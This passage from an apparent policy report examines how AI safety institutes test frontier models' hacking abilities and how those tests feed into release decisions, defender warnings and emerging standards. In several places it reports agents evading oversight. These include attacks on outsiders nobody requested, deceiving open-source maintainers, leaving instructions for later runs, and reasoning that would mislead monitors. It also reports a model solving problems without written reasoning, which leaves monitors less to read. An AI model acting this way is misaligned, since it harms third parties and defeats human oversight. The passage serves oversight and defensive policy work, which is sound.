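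Both companies benefit from being seen to cooperate well with governments. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the joint work took place but adds no figures. There is little reason to doubt that the institutes found the reported flaws, because a company rarely gains from inventing flaws in its own products.

### Who decides on a release?

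Developers decide when to release their models, and leading developers have written rules for that decision. The rules contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer promises extra safety or security measures. The developer chooses the thresholds, tests its own models against them and judges whether its precautions are good enough.

OpenAI calls its rules the Preparedness Framework and first published them in December 2023. They have two levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

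- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish when it has only a high-level goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. The company had concluded this the night before from its own tests and experts' assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated the model Critical, the first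 to reach that level. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, contains the main evidence. In one exercise, OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find a way to break into it. They supervised it for safety but suggested no ideas. After 29 hours the model had a working attack, but the experts then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It also broke into the core of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

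These results are impressive, but whether they meet the first condition depends on what "many" and "hardened" mean. The exercise covered one browser and one operating system, and Irregular had seen no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI chose the cautious interpretation. A company under more commercial pressure could interpret the same words less cautiously, and no outside body would have the authority to correct it.

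OpenAI can release a model rated Critical only once it has safeguards that it considers sufficient. An internal safety group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. For Astra, the leadership chose to restrict access. At first only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, and vetted defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. When OpenAI asked Astra to write demonstration exploits, the ordinary version completed 2.4 per cent of the tasks and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92 per cent.

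OpenAI based the Critical finding on its own tests and Irregular's. As far as the system card shows, no institute contributed to it. UK AISI examined how Astra behaves and how easily people could monitor it. In one test, Astra had to solve mathematics problems without writing down any reasoning. Its 50 per cent time horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Many monitors read a model's written reasoning, so they have less to read if the model can solve hard problems without writing any. AISI had little time and did not complete its tests of how well monitors work when Astra acts as an agent.

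The system card also includes AISI's early results on unrequested attacks, which looked much worse than OpenAI's own. OpenAI still released Astra, relying on its own tests and on live monitoring it had added. That may have been reasonable, but it shows that a worrying finding from an institute does not by itself stop a release.

There appears to be no public case in which one did, or in which an institute's finding alone caused a delay. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the company's slowdown in August to the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's own preliminary results for Astra. The US government forced two Anthropic models offline in June without a formal test. There may be private cases, since developers and institutes can keep results confidential. A developer might also fix a problem before announcing a release date, in which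 case outsiders would not notice a delay.

### Warnings to defenders

Organisations that might suffer an attack cannot repair a model or restrict access to it, but they can repair their own networks. After AISI published the Zero Energy results in December 2026, the NCSC's Peter Haigh used them to urge British organisations to do so. Besides the advice to deal with vulnerabilities within hours and take unmanageable old systems offline, Infosecurity Magazine reports that he told them to:

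- remove internet access from systems that don't need it, and protect the others with identity checks or a private network
- keep track of which systems are connected and who is responsible for each
- monitor continuously for suspicious activity and respond quickly
- make sure they can isolate and restore a compromised system while essential services continue
- use passkeys, protect administrators' accounts, test their backups and practise for incidents.

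Haigh also warned readers not to treat the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today.

The test supports some of this advice better than the rest. The models on Zero Energy exploited a router error that AISI had missed in its own review, which is a good reason to know exactly what connects to what. Speed of response matters too. If GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack of 15.4 hours began at six in the evening, it would finish at about 9:25 the next morning, so a company that checks its alarms only in office hours would have almost no time to react. But the models started inside the network, so the test provides little support for the advice about internet access, which is based on what the NCSC already knew about ordinary attacks.

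The link between test and warning is unusually direct. The NCSC had helped to review the security of Zero Energy, and *Securing the age of AI*, a BCS interview with GCHQ, which includes the NCSC, describes close work with AISI on models that can hack. Haigh admitted that none of his advice was new. The test changed how urgent it seemed, but there is no public evidence yet of whether organisations acted differently.

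The government could find out fairly cheaply whether a warning had any effect. For example, the NCSC runs a free service called Early Warning and could compare the number of sign-ups in the weeks before and after a warning. If sign-ups did not increase, the warning probably had little effect, though an increase would not prove that networks had become safer.

### Did the Mythos Preview results change policy?

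In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview was extraordinarily good at finding software flaws and too powerful to release publicly. It gave access only to a few large technology and financial companies. According to Business Standard, by early June Anthropic had counted 6,202 serious flaws that the model had found in open-source software, or roughly 100 a day.

UK AISI instead tested the model on hacking exercises and attacks on simulated networks, and published its results on 13 April. The results confirmed that the model was exceptionally good at hacking but could not confirm Anthropic's count of flaws in real software. AISI was also more guarded about what the results meant, stating in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* that it could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended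 systems.

British ministers responded that month with an open letter to business leaders. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told companies to plan for rapid improvement in AI models over the next year and cited AISI as the source of the government's expertise, according to Computer Weekly. WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* lists the measures ministers requested, including Early Warning and Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections. AISI's work clearly influenced the letter, but the letter created no new duties, and the cybersecurity bill and national action plan that Kendall mentioned were already under way.

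The government also tried frontier models in its own cyber defence. *When AI leaves the lab*, an official article on the trial, cites AISI's evaluations as evidence of rapid progress. It also gives the evaluations' limits as a reason for the trial, since a high score in an artificial environment may not carry over to real work. Here AISI's results led to more testing, a modest but probably useful effect.

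The largest policy response came from the United States, but AISI's part in it is much harder to establish. Business Standard reports that Mythos led the Trump administration to speed up its existing work on AI policy, which produced executive order 14409 in June. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, discussed the model with Anthropic's chief executive on 17 April, four days after AISI published, but the meeting might well have happened anyway. The order created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which deals with the large number of flaws that Anthropic had described and AISI had not measured.

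On the available evidence, Anthropic's claims about its own model did more to change American policy than an institute's measurements did. American officials may have taken the company more seriously because a government tester had confirmed that the model was unusually capable, but no public document supports this.

### What should institutes publish, and when?

In its first technical results, in May 2024, UK AISI referred to the models it had tested by colours such as Red and Purple instead of their names, according to Longterm Wiki. Readers could see that all the models were easy to jailbreak but not which companies had made them. AISI now names models and usually publishes success rates, the number of runs, token budgets and the main ways its tests differ from real conditions. It leaves out the steps of successful attacks. The table shows how soon after a model's release the institutes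 published some of their 2026 results.

| Model | Release | Published result | Time after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early April, to selected companies | AISI's cyber tests, 13 April | Less than two weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | April | AISI's cyber tests, 30 April | Less than a month |
| GLM-5.2 | June | CAISI's assessment, 17 July | Two to seven weeks |
| Kimi K3 | Late July (weights) | Joint cyber tests, 23 July | A few days before |
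| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | AISI's test of unrequested attacks, 28 September | 25 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | AISI's Zero Energy test, 1 December | 89 days |

Public results are most useful to people who must decide soon. A bank choosing an agent to write software would want to know how often the agent attacks outsiders, and a hospital needs to know how quickly it must replace old machines. The 89 days before the Zero Energy results are most of a four-month lag between closed and open-weight models. AISI probably could not have been much faster, because the range took five months to build and was unlikely to be ready in September.

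Fast publication also has drawbacks. On 30 April AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch, but AISI's figure in May was 3 of 10. News outlets also turn small differences into rankings. Digital Today relayed a report that GPT-5.5 had beaten Mythos on the hardest tasks, by 71.4 per cent to 68.6 per cent, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

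A more serious objection is that criminals can learn from a published result which model to use. The result can also serve as advertising, since a security company may want to buy whichever model a government has just found to be best at hacking. The objection is fairly weak for closed models, because their developers publish similar scores themselves and can restrict access. It is stronger for open-weight models, which a criminal can download the same day. But defenders need the warning most for these models, because nobody can withdraw them. Defenders at least had the joint results on Kimi K3 before its weights were released.

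Publishing the tasks themselves would do more harm, because a model may learn the answers in training. OpenAI ran into this problem with ExploitBench, the public test of known browser flaws. Astra scored 100 per cent, but OpenAI suspected that its training data included some of the flaws. In one task, the model failed to exploit the intended flaw, then broke in using a different published flaw it recalled. OpenAI then built a private version with 20 flaws that had become public only after the model's knowledge cutoff.

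In ordinary computer security, someone who finds a flaw customarily tells the maker privately, waits for a repair and then publishes. This works for weaknesses in a model's safeguards. For example, the public learned of the ChatGPT Agent flaws only after OpenAI had fixed them. But a developer cannot patch a model's skill at hacking, so there is no repair to wait for. The closest equivalent is to give defenders time to prepare. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November and published 18 days later. An institute could use such an interval to brief hospitals, power companies and others that would need the longest to act.

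## How does a testing method become a standard?

Irregular and UK AISI reported seemingly opposite results for GPT-6 Astra against "hardened" targets, probably because they defined "hardened" differently. A standard would give them a shared definition. It is a documented, agreed way of doing something that a recognised body has adopted. Standards are usually voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. No standard appears to exist yet for testing how well AI models hack, though there are drafts, official guidance and shared software.

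### From one laboratory to a contract

A testing method begins as one team's practice. The first step toward making it a standard is to write it down in enough detail for other teams to repeat it. In July 2026, the institutes' International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which recommends that outside evaluators record the model version, every setting, the exact version of the test code and the company whose servers ran the model. The company matters because the same open-weight model can have different abilities when offered by different companies, for example if one has compressed it to save money.

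Next, other laboratories have to repeat the test. Suppose two institutes each run it 40 times on a model whose true success rate is 50 per cent. Chance alone will make their scores differ, with a standard error of

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 40) ≈ 0.112

or about 11 percentage points. In 95 of 100 such comparisons, the scores will be within about 22 points of each other. If they are 40 points apart, the institutes are probably doing something differently that the written procedure doesn't mention. Finding such gaps is the main benefit of repetition.

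A government agency or a group of institutes can publish a testing method as guidance. This needs no vote, and the agency can revise the text at any time. A standards body works more slowly, through committees, drafts and rounds of comments. In the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a final draft passes only if two-thirds of the countries active in the committee support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it.

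The last step is a reference in a law or contract, which can make a voluntary text compulsory. Guidance sometimes becomes compulsory this way without a vote in any standards body. For instance, NIST's SP 800-172 is a set of security measures for contractors that hold sensitive government information. It is not binding by itself, but the Pentagon requires 24 of the measures for the highest level of its certification scheme, according to Mondaq's *Contractors Should Prepare As NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements For Protecting Controlled*. Those 24 come from the 2021 version, and the revision NIST published in May 2026 will not count for certification until the Pentagon makes new rules.

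### Which parts are ready?

A format for reporting results is the easiest part to standardise. Testers would have to state the number of runs, the token budget, the safeguards and how they treated cheating, but they could keep their own tests. UK AISI already publishes most of this information. A common vocabulary is also achievable. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a NIST draft of 9 November, defines terms for attacks on AI systems so that other standards can use the same language.

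Test procedures vary more in how ready they are to become standards. The network's advice covers tests that a computer can run and grade automatically, and its members agree on many aspects of these. It doesn't cover tests of agents, safeguards, propensity or human uplift, or how to interpret results. The network notes that many of the practices also apply to agents, but the excluded areas include most of the cyber testing that institutes do. Procedures for narrow tasks are therefore nearly ready, and procedures for cyber ranges are partly ready. Procedures for measuring whether a model attacks without being asked need more research, because small changes to the scenario or instructions can change the results a lot.

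Access conditions are technically simple to standardize, but getting developers to agree to them is difficult. A standard could specify a minimum number of days for testing, how many copies of the model testers may run at once, and whether they can switch off safeguards and read the model's reasoning. Even a voluntary standard would help readers of an institute's reports, because the institute could report that a developer had given it less access than the standard recommends.

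Mandatory safeguards are much further off. A rule that safeguards must be "strong enough" requires an agreed measure of strength. The time a human expert takes to find a jailbreak has become a poor measure because software can now search for them.

Capability thresholds are also not ready to become a standard, although developers agree on their general form. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) finds that members' rules mostly contain versions of two thresholds, one for a model that gives significant help to people with little hacking expertise and one for a model that carries out whole attacks by itself. It also finds no agreement on what counts as "significant" help or how secure a "well-protected" target must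 be.

These gaps matter when someone applies the thresholds to a result. The table compares the six companies' wording as of January 2026, in shortened form, with GPT-6.2 Astra's result on Zero Energy, where it succeeded in all 12 runs. The last column is a judgement, not the companies' own assessment.

| Company | Threshold for concern | Does the Zero Energy result settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Probably met, though the model started inside the network |
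| Meta ("Cyber 1") | Takes over a corporate-scale network protected to best practice, such as a fully patched one | No, because some protections were off and the network was small |
| Anthropic | Greatly improves or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks, such as extensive intrusions that are hard to detect | No, because nobody tried to detect the model |
| Microsoft ("High") | Helps a low-to-medium-skilled person carry out highly disruptive attacks | No, because no human attacker took part |
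| Amazon | Lets a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their use | No, for the same reason |
| Google DeepMind | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | No, because this needs an estimate of harm |

Therefore, even a perfect score on AISI's hardest test clearly answers at most one of the six questions. The Forum sensibly recommends judging thresholds on many kinds of evidence together, but this leaves each company free to weigh the evidence in its own way.

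The companies don't share many tests either. The Forum lists nine public benchmarks that members have cited for cyber risk, but only two appear in more than one company's documents. One of these, SWE-bench Verified, tests a model's ability to repair software rather than break into it. The list is incomplete, and companies may share more tests in private, but the list shows little sign of a common method.

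As an informal standard, the Forum's report is useful mainly for showing where companies' promises already overlap. It would be a weak basis for a binding threshold because the companies that wrote the report would have to meet the threshold.

### NIST's long row of drafts

The US route begins with guidance from NIST. Its draft on misuse risk is the oldest of those below and still seems unfinished.

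| Document | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | Managing the risk that people misuse a model | Second draft, January 2025; comments closed 15 March 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests of language models | First draft, January 2026; comments closed 31 March 2026 |
| AI 200-2 | How an organisation can build its own tests | First draft, August 2026; comments closed 6 October 2026 |
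| SP 2400-102 | Terms for attacks on AI systems | Draft, November 2026 |
| SP 2400-801 | Measuring how much AI helps people do something harmful | First draft, November 2026; comments open until 22 February 2027 |

The first draft of AI 800-1 came out in July 2024, and the US institute released the second on 15 January 2025, days before the change of administration. After comments from more than 70 experts, the institute added an appendix on cyber misuse and more advice for developers of open models, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The second draft also put more weight on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could do with existing tools. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* ends with the close of comments in March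 2025.

AI 800-2 is narrower. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it covers how testers should choose and run benchmarks, and how they should analyse and report the results. The US centre drew partly on its experience of testing models with American companies, and expected to publish guidelines for other kinds of test later. SP 2400-801, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), appears to be one of these. It covers uplift, the subject on which institutes have published least in their work on hacking.

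A draft can still have influence. The International Network's document builds on AI 800-2 and in July 2026 still linked to the January draft. But a draft is poorly suited to contracts or laws, because buyers and lawmakers need to know that the text they refer to won't change soon.

NIST has also worked on the statistics of testing. Its AI 800-3 applies generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs) to the scores of 22 language models on three benchmarks. It treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions, which separates the luck of a single attempt from the luck of which questions the testers picked. NIST found that this often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. For a cyber range, luck in the choice of test is the bigger problem, because the tester has only one or two networks.

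AI 200-2, by contrast, gives organisations a four-stage method for designing tests around their own needs instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes. (ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, represents the United States in ISO.) This suits a hospital choosing a chatbot, but it does not help two governments that want to compare results on the same model.

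Much of NIST's outside advice comes through the consortium it founded in early 2024 with more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations. The consortium's newest task group to take up agents, Task Group 8, deals with their capabilities, monitoring and containment. Developers have the most experience of these problems, so NIST should consult them. But developers also benefit from rules that are cheap to follow, so the consortium's advice is more convincing when independent testers and likely victims of an attack have also contributed.

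On 27 July 2026 NIST went beyond written guidance and launched a testing platform, AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the platform grades models on data available only through the programme, so developers cannot train a model on the questions. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test* says the first tests are for models that interpret images as well as text, so the platform does not yet test hacking ability. But its combination of a public procedure and secret questions would suit hacking tests well.

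Government purchasing is probably the most direct way for the centre's methods to become binding terms. The centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for other federal agencies, to support AI evaluation when agencies choose models for a shared government platform. If the purchasing agency made a test result a condition of sale, companies would have a commercial reason to follow the method even without a new law.

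### Ten practices for agents that get out of hand

After the incidents of summer 2026, US agencies agreed on guidance for running tests safely much faster than on guidance for how to test. On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. Task Group 8 gave feedback, and the agencies drew on existing guidance for computer security incidents, according to the government news site ExecutiveGov.

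The practices introduce the term "SI control incident", where "SI" stands for super intelligence. According to a law firm's account in the National Law Review, such an incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the controls, security measures, or explicit or implicit policies an operator uses to limit a task or keep it under human oversight. A near-miss is an event that falls short of an incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

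The word "implicit" extends the definition to limits that nobody stated. In AISI's July 2026 incident, nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, but any reasonable operator would have expected them to, so their attacks on an open-source project would still count. The word "uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker has directed. If an email agent forwards a bank statement because of hidden text, that is an ordinary security incident rather than a control incident.

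Other cases are harder to classify. In AISI's tests, one agent left accounts and instructions in public places, and agents in later runs used them. It is unclear whether the later agents acted without instruction or followed an "adversarial source". The second reading would treat an agent as an attacker against its own operator, which would exclude some of the clearest failures of control from the statistics. A final standard should specify how to classify such cases.

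The practices follow an incident from start to finish:

- **Prepare.** Give agents as little access as possible, allow connections only to listed addresses, and expect agents to find any mistakes in the set-up. Start a run only after an assessment of its risks.
- **Detect.** Watch the model, the surrounding software and the network, place decoys that reveal an escaped agent, and test whether an agent can fool the monitors.
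- **Respond.** Shut down the agent automatically, pause similar ones, cancel any passwords it obtained and keep enough records to reconstruct what it did.
- **Recover.** Rebuild from a known clean copy, and check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.
- **Report.** Tell everyone affected, including third parties whose systems were only a stepping stone, meet legal duties, and send voluntary reports to CAISSI and the NSA.

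Several of these practices respond to failures from that summer, such as AISI's late alert and the monitor that Mythos 5's reasoning would have misled. To guard against the second kind of failure, the practices include checking key facts with humans and with models from a different family. They also include a warning that a clumsy correction after an incident in training could teach the model to hide its behaviour better.

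The document is guidance, but it may come to carry legal weight. The law firm expects courts to use it to judge whether a company acted reasonably, and expects insurers and business partners to adopt its definitions in questionnaires and contracts. That is plausible, because a judge deciding whether a developer was careless will look for an official description of care. One of the firm's lawyers contributes to NIST's consortium, so the firm is not completely independent.

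NIST plans to revise SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that one part of the revision may cover security incidents involving AI, and another may cover harm that AI causes through misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. Some of the more than 400 participants at a May 2026 workshop had asked for common reporting formats and consistent terms for classifying incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Without them, two developers could report the same kind of event under different names, or fail to report it.

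### What Europe's code asks for

In Europe, the law came before the detailed testing methods, which are still being developed. The AI Act does not describe the tests it requires. The code of practice, drafted by independent experts for the Commission and published in July 2025, provides some of the detail for developers that choose to sign it.

The code's safety and security chapter lists cyber offence among four risks that every signatory with such a model must assess. The others are loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure. The risk includes both helping less skilled attackers and increasing the impact of skilled ones, for example by automating the discovery of software flaws.

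An appendix to the chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out in a footnote. This means the result must follow from the test, carry over to conditions outside it, and come out much the same when someone repeats it. Under the code, developers should also try as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring out a model's abilities, and in many cases should use independent outside evaluators.

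The code does not set a token budget, a number of runs or a score at which a model becomes dangerous. Signatories define their own levels of risk and justify them to the AI Office. One company could test with a budget of 10 million tokens and another with 100 million, and both could argue that they had met the code. This flexibility was probably necessary in 2025, but it means the AI Office will have to judge each company's reasoning case by case.

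A harmonised European standard would be more definite. The Commission asks a European standards organisation to write it. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the law the standard covers. Anyone who wants to fine the company must then overcome that presumption. The joint AI committee of two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, has concentrated on high-risk uses such as software for hiring, and it missed its original deadline of April 2025. The Commission's original request did not cover general-purpose models, so a standard for testing how well they hack would need further work even after the committee catches up.

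International committees have produced more standards for managing AI than for measuring it. ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It sets out how an organisation should run an AI management system, with responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews, and auditors can certify that the organisation does so. Certification is evidence that procedures are orderly, but it gives almost no evidence of how dangerous a model is. A newer ISO/IEC series, 42119, covers testing AI systems, and an older standard, 17025, sets competence requirements for testing laboratories of every kind. Governments could use 17025 to accredit private evaluators before anyone agrees on a test of models' hacking ability, because it requires laboratories to validate their methods and estimate their uncertainty whatever they measure.

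The clearest example of a government text quickly becoming a standard comes from ETSI, the third European standards organisation. In January 2025, the British government published a code of practice for the cybersecurity of AI, with the NCSC's help. ETSI turned it into a technical specification that April and a full European standard within about a year of the code's publication. The standard covers protecting AI systems from attackers, not what those systems could do to others. Still, it shows that a standards body can act within months if a government brings a finished draft on a subject where experts mostly agree.

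### Should institutes write the standards?

Kristina Fort's *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety* (2024) argued that institutes are particularly well placed to contribute to standards. They have technical experts, a mandate to work with other countries, and enough standing as government bodies to bring companies and researchers together. Few other organisations have all three. A standards committee may well lack people who have tested a frontier model, and developers who send experts to a committee also have a commercial interest in the standards it writes.

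Fort compared three groups of countries: the signatories of a declaration on AI safety made in Seoul in May 2024, those signatories plus China, and a globally inclusive group. A small group of allies can agree faster. But the best open-weight models often come from China, and a method that Chinese developers ignore would leave out some of the models that matter most to defenders. China already votes in ISO's committee on AI like any other active member, which partly settles the choice there.

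Events since 2024 support the first half of Fort's argument better than the second. The institutes have contributed real technical work. UK AISI published its elicitation protocol, the British and American institutes wrote joint advice on reading the records of test runs, and the network used both in its document. The institutes' ability to bring countries together depends more on politics. When the network published its first agreed practices, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) described US participation as a way to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Other countries can use a good statistical method whatever its sponsor's motives, but a Chinese delegate has reason to resist a text introduced that way.

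Institutes also have no vote in ISO, where each country's national standards body has one, so they have to persuade those bodies and send people to meetings for years. A centre with a budget of $10 million has to take engineers off model testing to do this.

UK AISI may have had more effect through software than through committees. In May 2024 it released Inspect, a free, open-source program for running tests. Inspect connects a model to a task, gives the model tools in a sandbox, scores the result and keeps a record in a common format. A second laboratory can download the task and run it instead of rebuilding it from a written description, which removes many small differences caused by details the description left out. The network recommends such software, naming Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot as examples.

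Shared software does not make results comparable by itself, since two teams can use Inspect with different budgets, prompts and tools. A mistake in the software can also affect everyone who uses it. Nobody voted to make Inspect a standard, and AISI can change it at any time, although anyone who disagrees can copy the code and maintain a separate version. This arrangement is fairly good for a field that changes every few months.

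### What a standard network test would have to fix

Suppose two institutes each run the same model 20 times on the same simulated network. With a budget of 100 million tokens, the model reaches the goal by permitted means in 12 runs, uses a forbidden shortcut in 2 and fails in 6. The first institute uses that budget, counts shortcuts as successes and reports a success rate of 70 per cent. The second stops at 50 million tokens, when only 5 of the 12 permitted runs have reached the goal, and counts shortcuts as failures, so it reports 25 per cent. Both results are correct, but they differ because the institutes chose different token budgets and scoring rules.

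The table lists what a standard would have to settle before the two figures could be compared. The rules are illustrations.

| Matter | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Network | Both institutes use the same sealed copy, with the same security updates and a list of any protections that are off |
| Start and goal | One machine inside the network and no passwords; the goal is a specific piece of data |
| Token budget | 100 million per run, with results also given at 10, 25 and 50 million |
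| Tools | One public scaffold for the main score; a second score for each institute's best set-up |
| Internet | None; local copies of an agreed list of tools |
| Defenders | None in the basic test; one fixed version of an AI defender in a second test |
| Safeguards | Off, with a note of any that the developer left on |
| Number of runs | At least 40, all of them reported |
| Rule-breaking | Counts as failure in the main score; the report also gives the number of such runs and the score if they are left out |
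| Reporting | Model version, dates, costs, confidence interval and departures from the procedure |

A common scaffold makes models easier to compare, but it may suit one model better than another and so hide what the second can do. The two scores for tools address this conflict by letting readers see how much the extra effort gained. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says testers should always grade answers in the same way, but whether they should prompt every model in the same way depends on what they want to know.

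Forty runs would still leave a fairly wide margin of error. The number needed for a margin of E either side is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

where p is the success rate. At a rate of 50 per cent, a margin of 10 percentage points takes about 96 runs. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, these would cost about $16,000, which an institute could afford. Time is harder. If a developer allowed only eight copies at once and each run took 15.4 hours, 96 runs would take nearly eight days, twice as long as AISI had with that model. A rule about the number of runs is therefore worth little without one about access.

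Defenders would be the most contentious part of the test to standardize. Both institutes could use the same version of an AI defender, but it would soon be weak compared with newer attackers. The institutes would have to replace it from time to time and retest a few older models so that old and new scores could be compared.

Even perfect agreement between the two institutes would not show that the network resembles a real company.

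### Would it be out of date on arrival?

ISO commonly allows up to three years to develop a standard. If UK AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months continued for that long, the time horizon would grow by a factor of

2^(36/4.7) ≈ 200

between the first draft and publication. Nobody should rely on such an extrapolation, but even a much slower trend would turn the hardest tasks in the draft into easy ones.

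The usual approach is to standardise the procedure but not the tasks, much as schools replace exam questions every year but keep the same rules for invigilation and marking. The think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS, 2024) similarly recommended that NIST's evaluation guidelines focus on desired outcomes rather than specific technical methods. A rule requiring testers to try at least as hard as a likely attacker will stay useful longer than one requiring them to use 2.5 million tokens.

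This answer is only partly satisfactory. An outcome is harder to check than a number, and two testers can disagree about whether they have reached it, which is the weakness of the European code. Procedures also go out of date. Until 2026, few people would have thought to include a rule against befriending and deceiving the maintainers of open-source software. It might be better to have a stable standard for reporting, statistics and laboratory competence, and a separate annex of budgets, tools and networks that institutes could replace every few months.

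Laws and contracts would then have to say which version they mean. A contract that names a fixed version can keep old requirements in force, as the Pentagon's continued use of the 2021 security measures shows. If the contract refers to "the latest version" instead, companies cannot know in advance what they have agreed to, and the people who maintain the annex gain a power that no legislature has examined closely.

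Setting a standard too early can also make a poor method permanent. When NIST first consulted on AI 800-1, the trade association SIIA suggested labeling practices "aspirational" where technical guidance was lacking. Companies have an interest in weaker obligations, but the suggestion is a good one because testers could then see which rules rest on evidence and which are the committee's best guess.

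How quickly people agree on a standard depends a lot on its scope. ETSI needed only months for its specification because the subject was fairly settled, and the three US agencies published their ten practices less than three months after the worst incidents. A narrow standard for reporting cyber results could probably be agreed that quickly. One that also tried to decide which models are too dangerous to release would probably take longer, because companies and governments would fight over the decision.

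### Can an open standard work with a secret threshold?

The US government's cyber benchmark is classified, so other countries and most researchers cannot repeat the test. The later steps toward a standard depend on that repetition.

Secrecy about the test questions is easier to accommodate. NIST's evaluation platform already combines withheld data with a public programme, and the same approach could work for hacking tests. Institutes could publish the procedure and a practice network, but keep the networks they use for real tests secret. An outside laboratory would first run the test on the practice network. If its results matched the institute's, people would have some reason to trust both sets of results on the secret networks.

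The threshold is more difficult. A public standard can produce a score and leave the NSA to decide privately whether the score is high enough. Allies could then compare models even if they disagreed about the threshold or did not know which one the US used. But a developer could submit several versions of a model, learn which ones counted as covered, and gradually work out the threshold from their public scores. The agencies would therefore want to base the decision on some secret evidence as well.

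Keeping part of the decision secret also limits what the standard can achieve. If two models performed equally well on the standard's public procedure but the government restricted only one, outsiders could not tell whether the classified tests had found a real difference or officials had favoured a company. The independent assessors that the Federation of American Scientists has proposed could check which had happened.

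## Can institutes in different countries agree on common tests?

Ten governments have agreed on good practice for simple automated tests of AI models, and some of their institutes have run hacking tests together. They have not yet agreed on a common test of how well AI agents hack, and no public agreement appears to require one institute to accept another's results.

### What has the International Network agreed?

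The members of the International Network are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network has no power over its members or developers, but it gives members' experts a place to compare methods and publish advice.

The US centre hosted the December 2025 meeting in San Diego, where the network took its current name and focus. Britain became the network's coordinator, and the UK government expected this role to include helping to shape rigorous ways of measuring AI.

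AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the first product of the new focus, appeared in February 2026 and lists eight areas of agreement. For example, testers should decide what they want to find out before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and look for faults in their results even when money is short. They should also consider how safeguards work in different languages. Two institutes could follow all of this advice and still choose very different token budgets. The members left five questions open, including how much testers should reveal about dangerous capabilities and how flexible a common report template should be.

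The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives more specific advice in the best-practice document it completed for its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. It recommends dividing a set of tasks into three groups. Testers use a handful of tasks to try things out and 70 to 80 per cent to improve their prompts and settings. They keep the other 20 to 30 per cent unseen until the final test, so that they don't report results on questions they used to adjust the set-up. The percentages are only a rule of thumb. With UK AISI's 95 narrow tasks, the final test would have at most 28 tasks, and an institute with two cyber ranges could hardly divide them.

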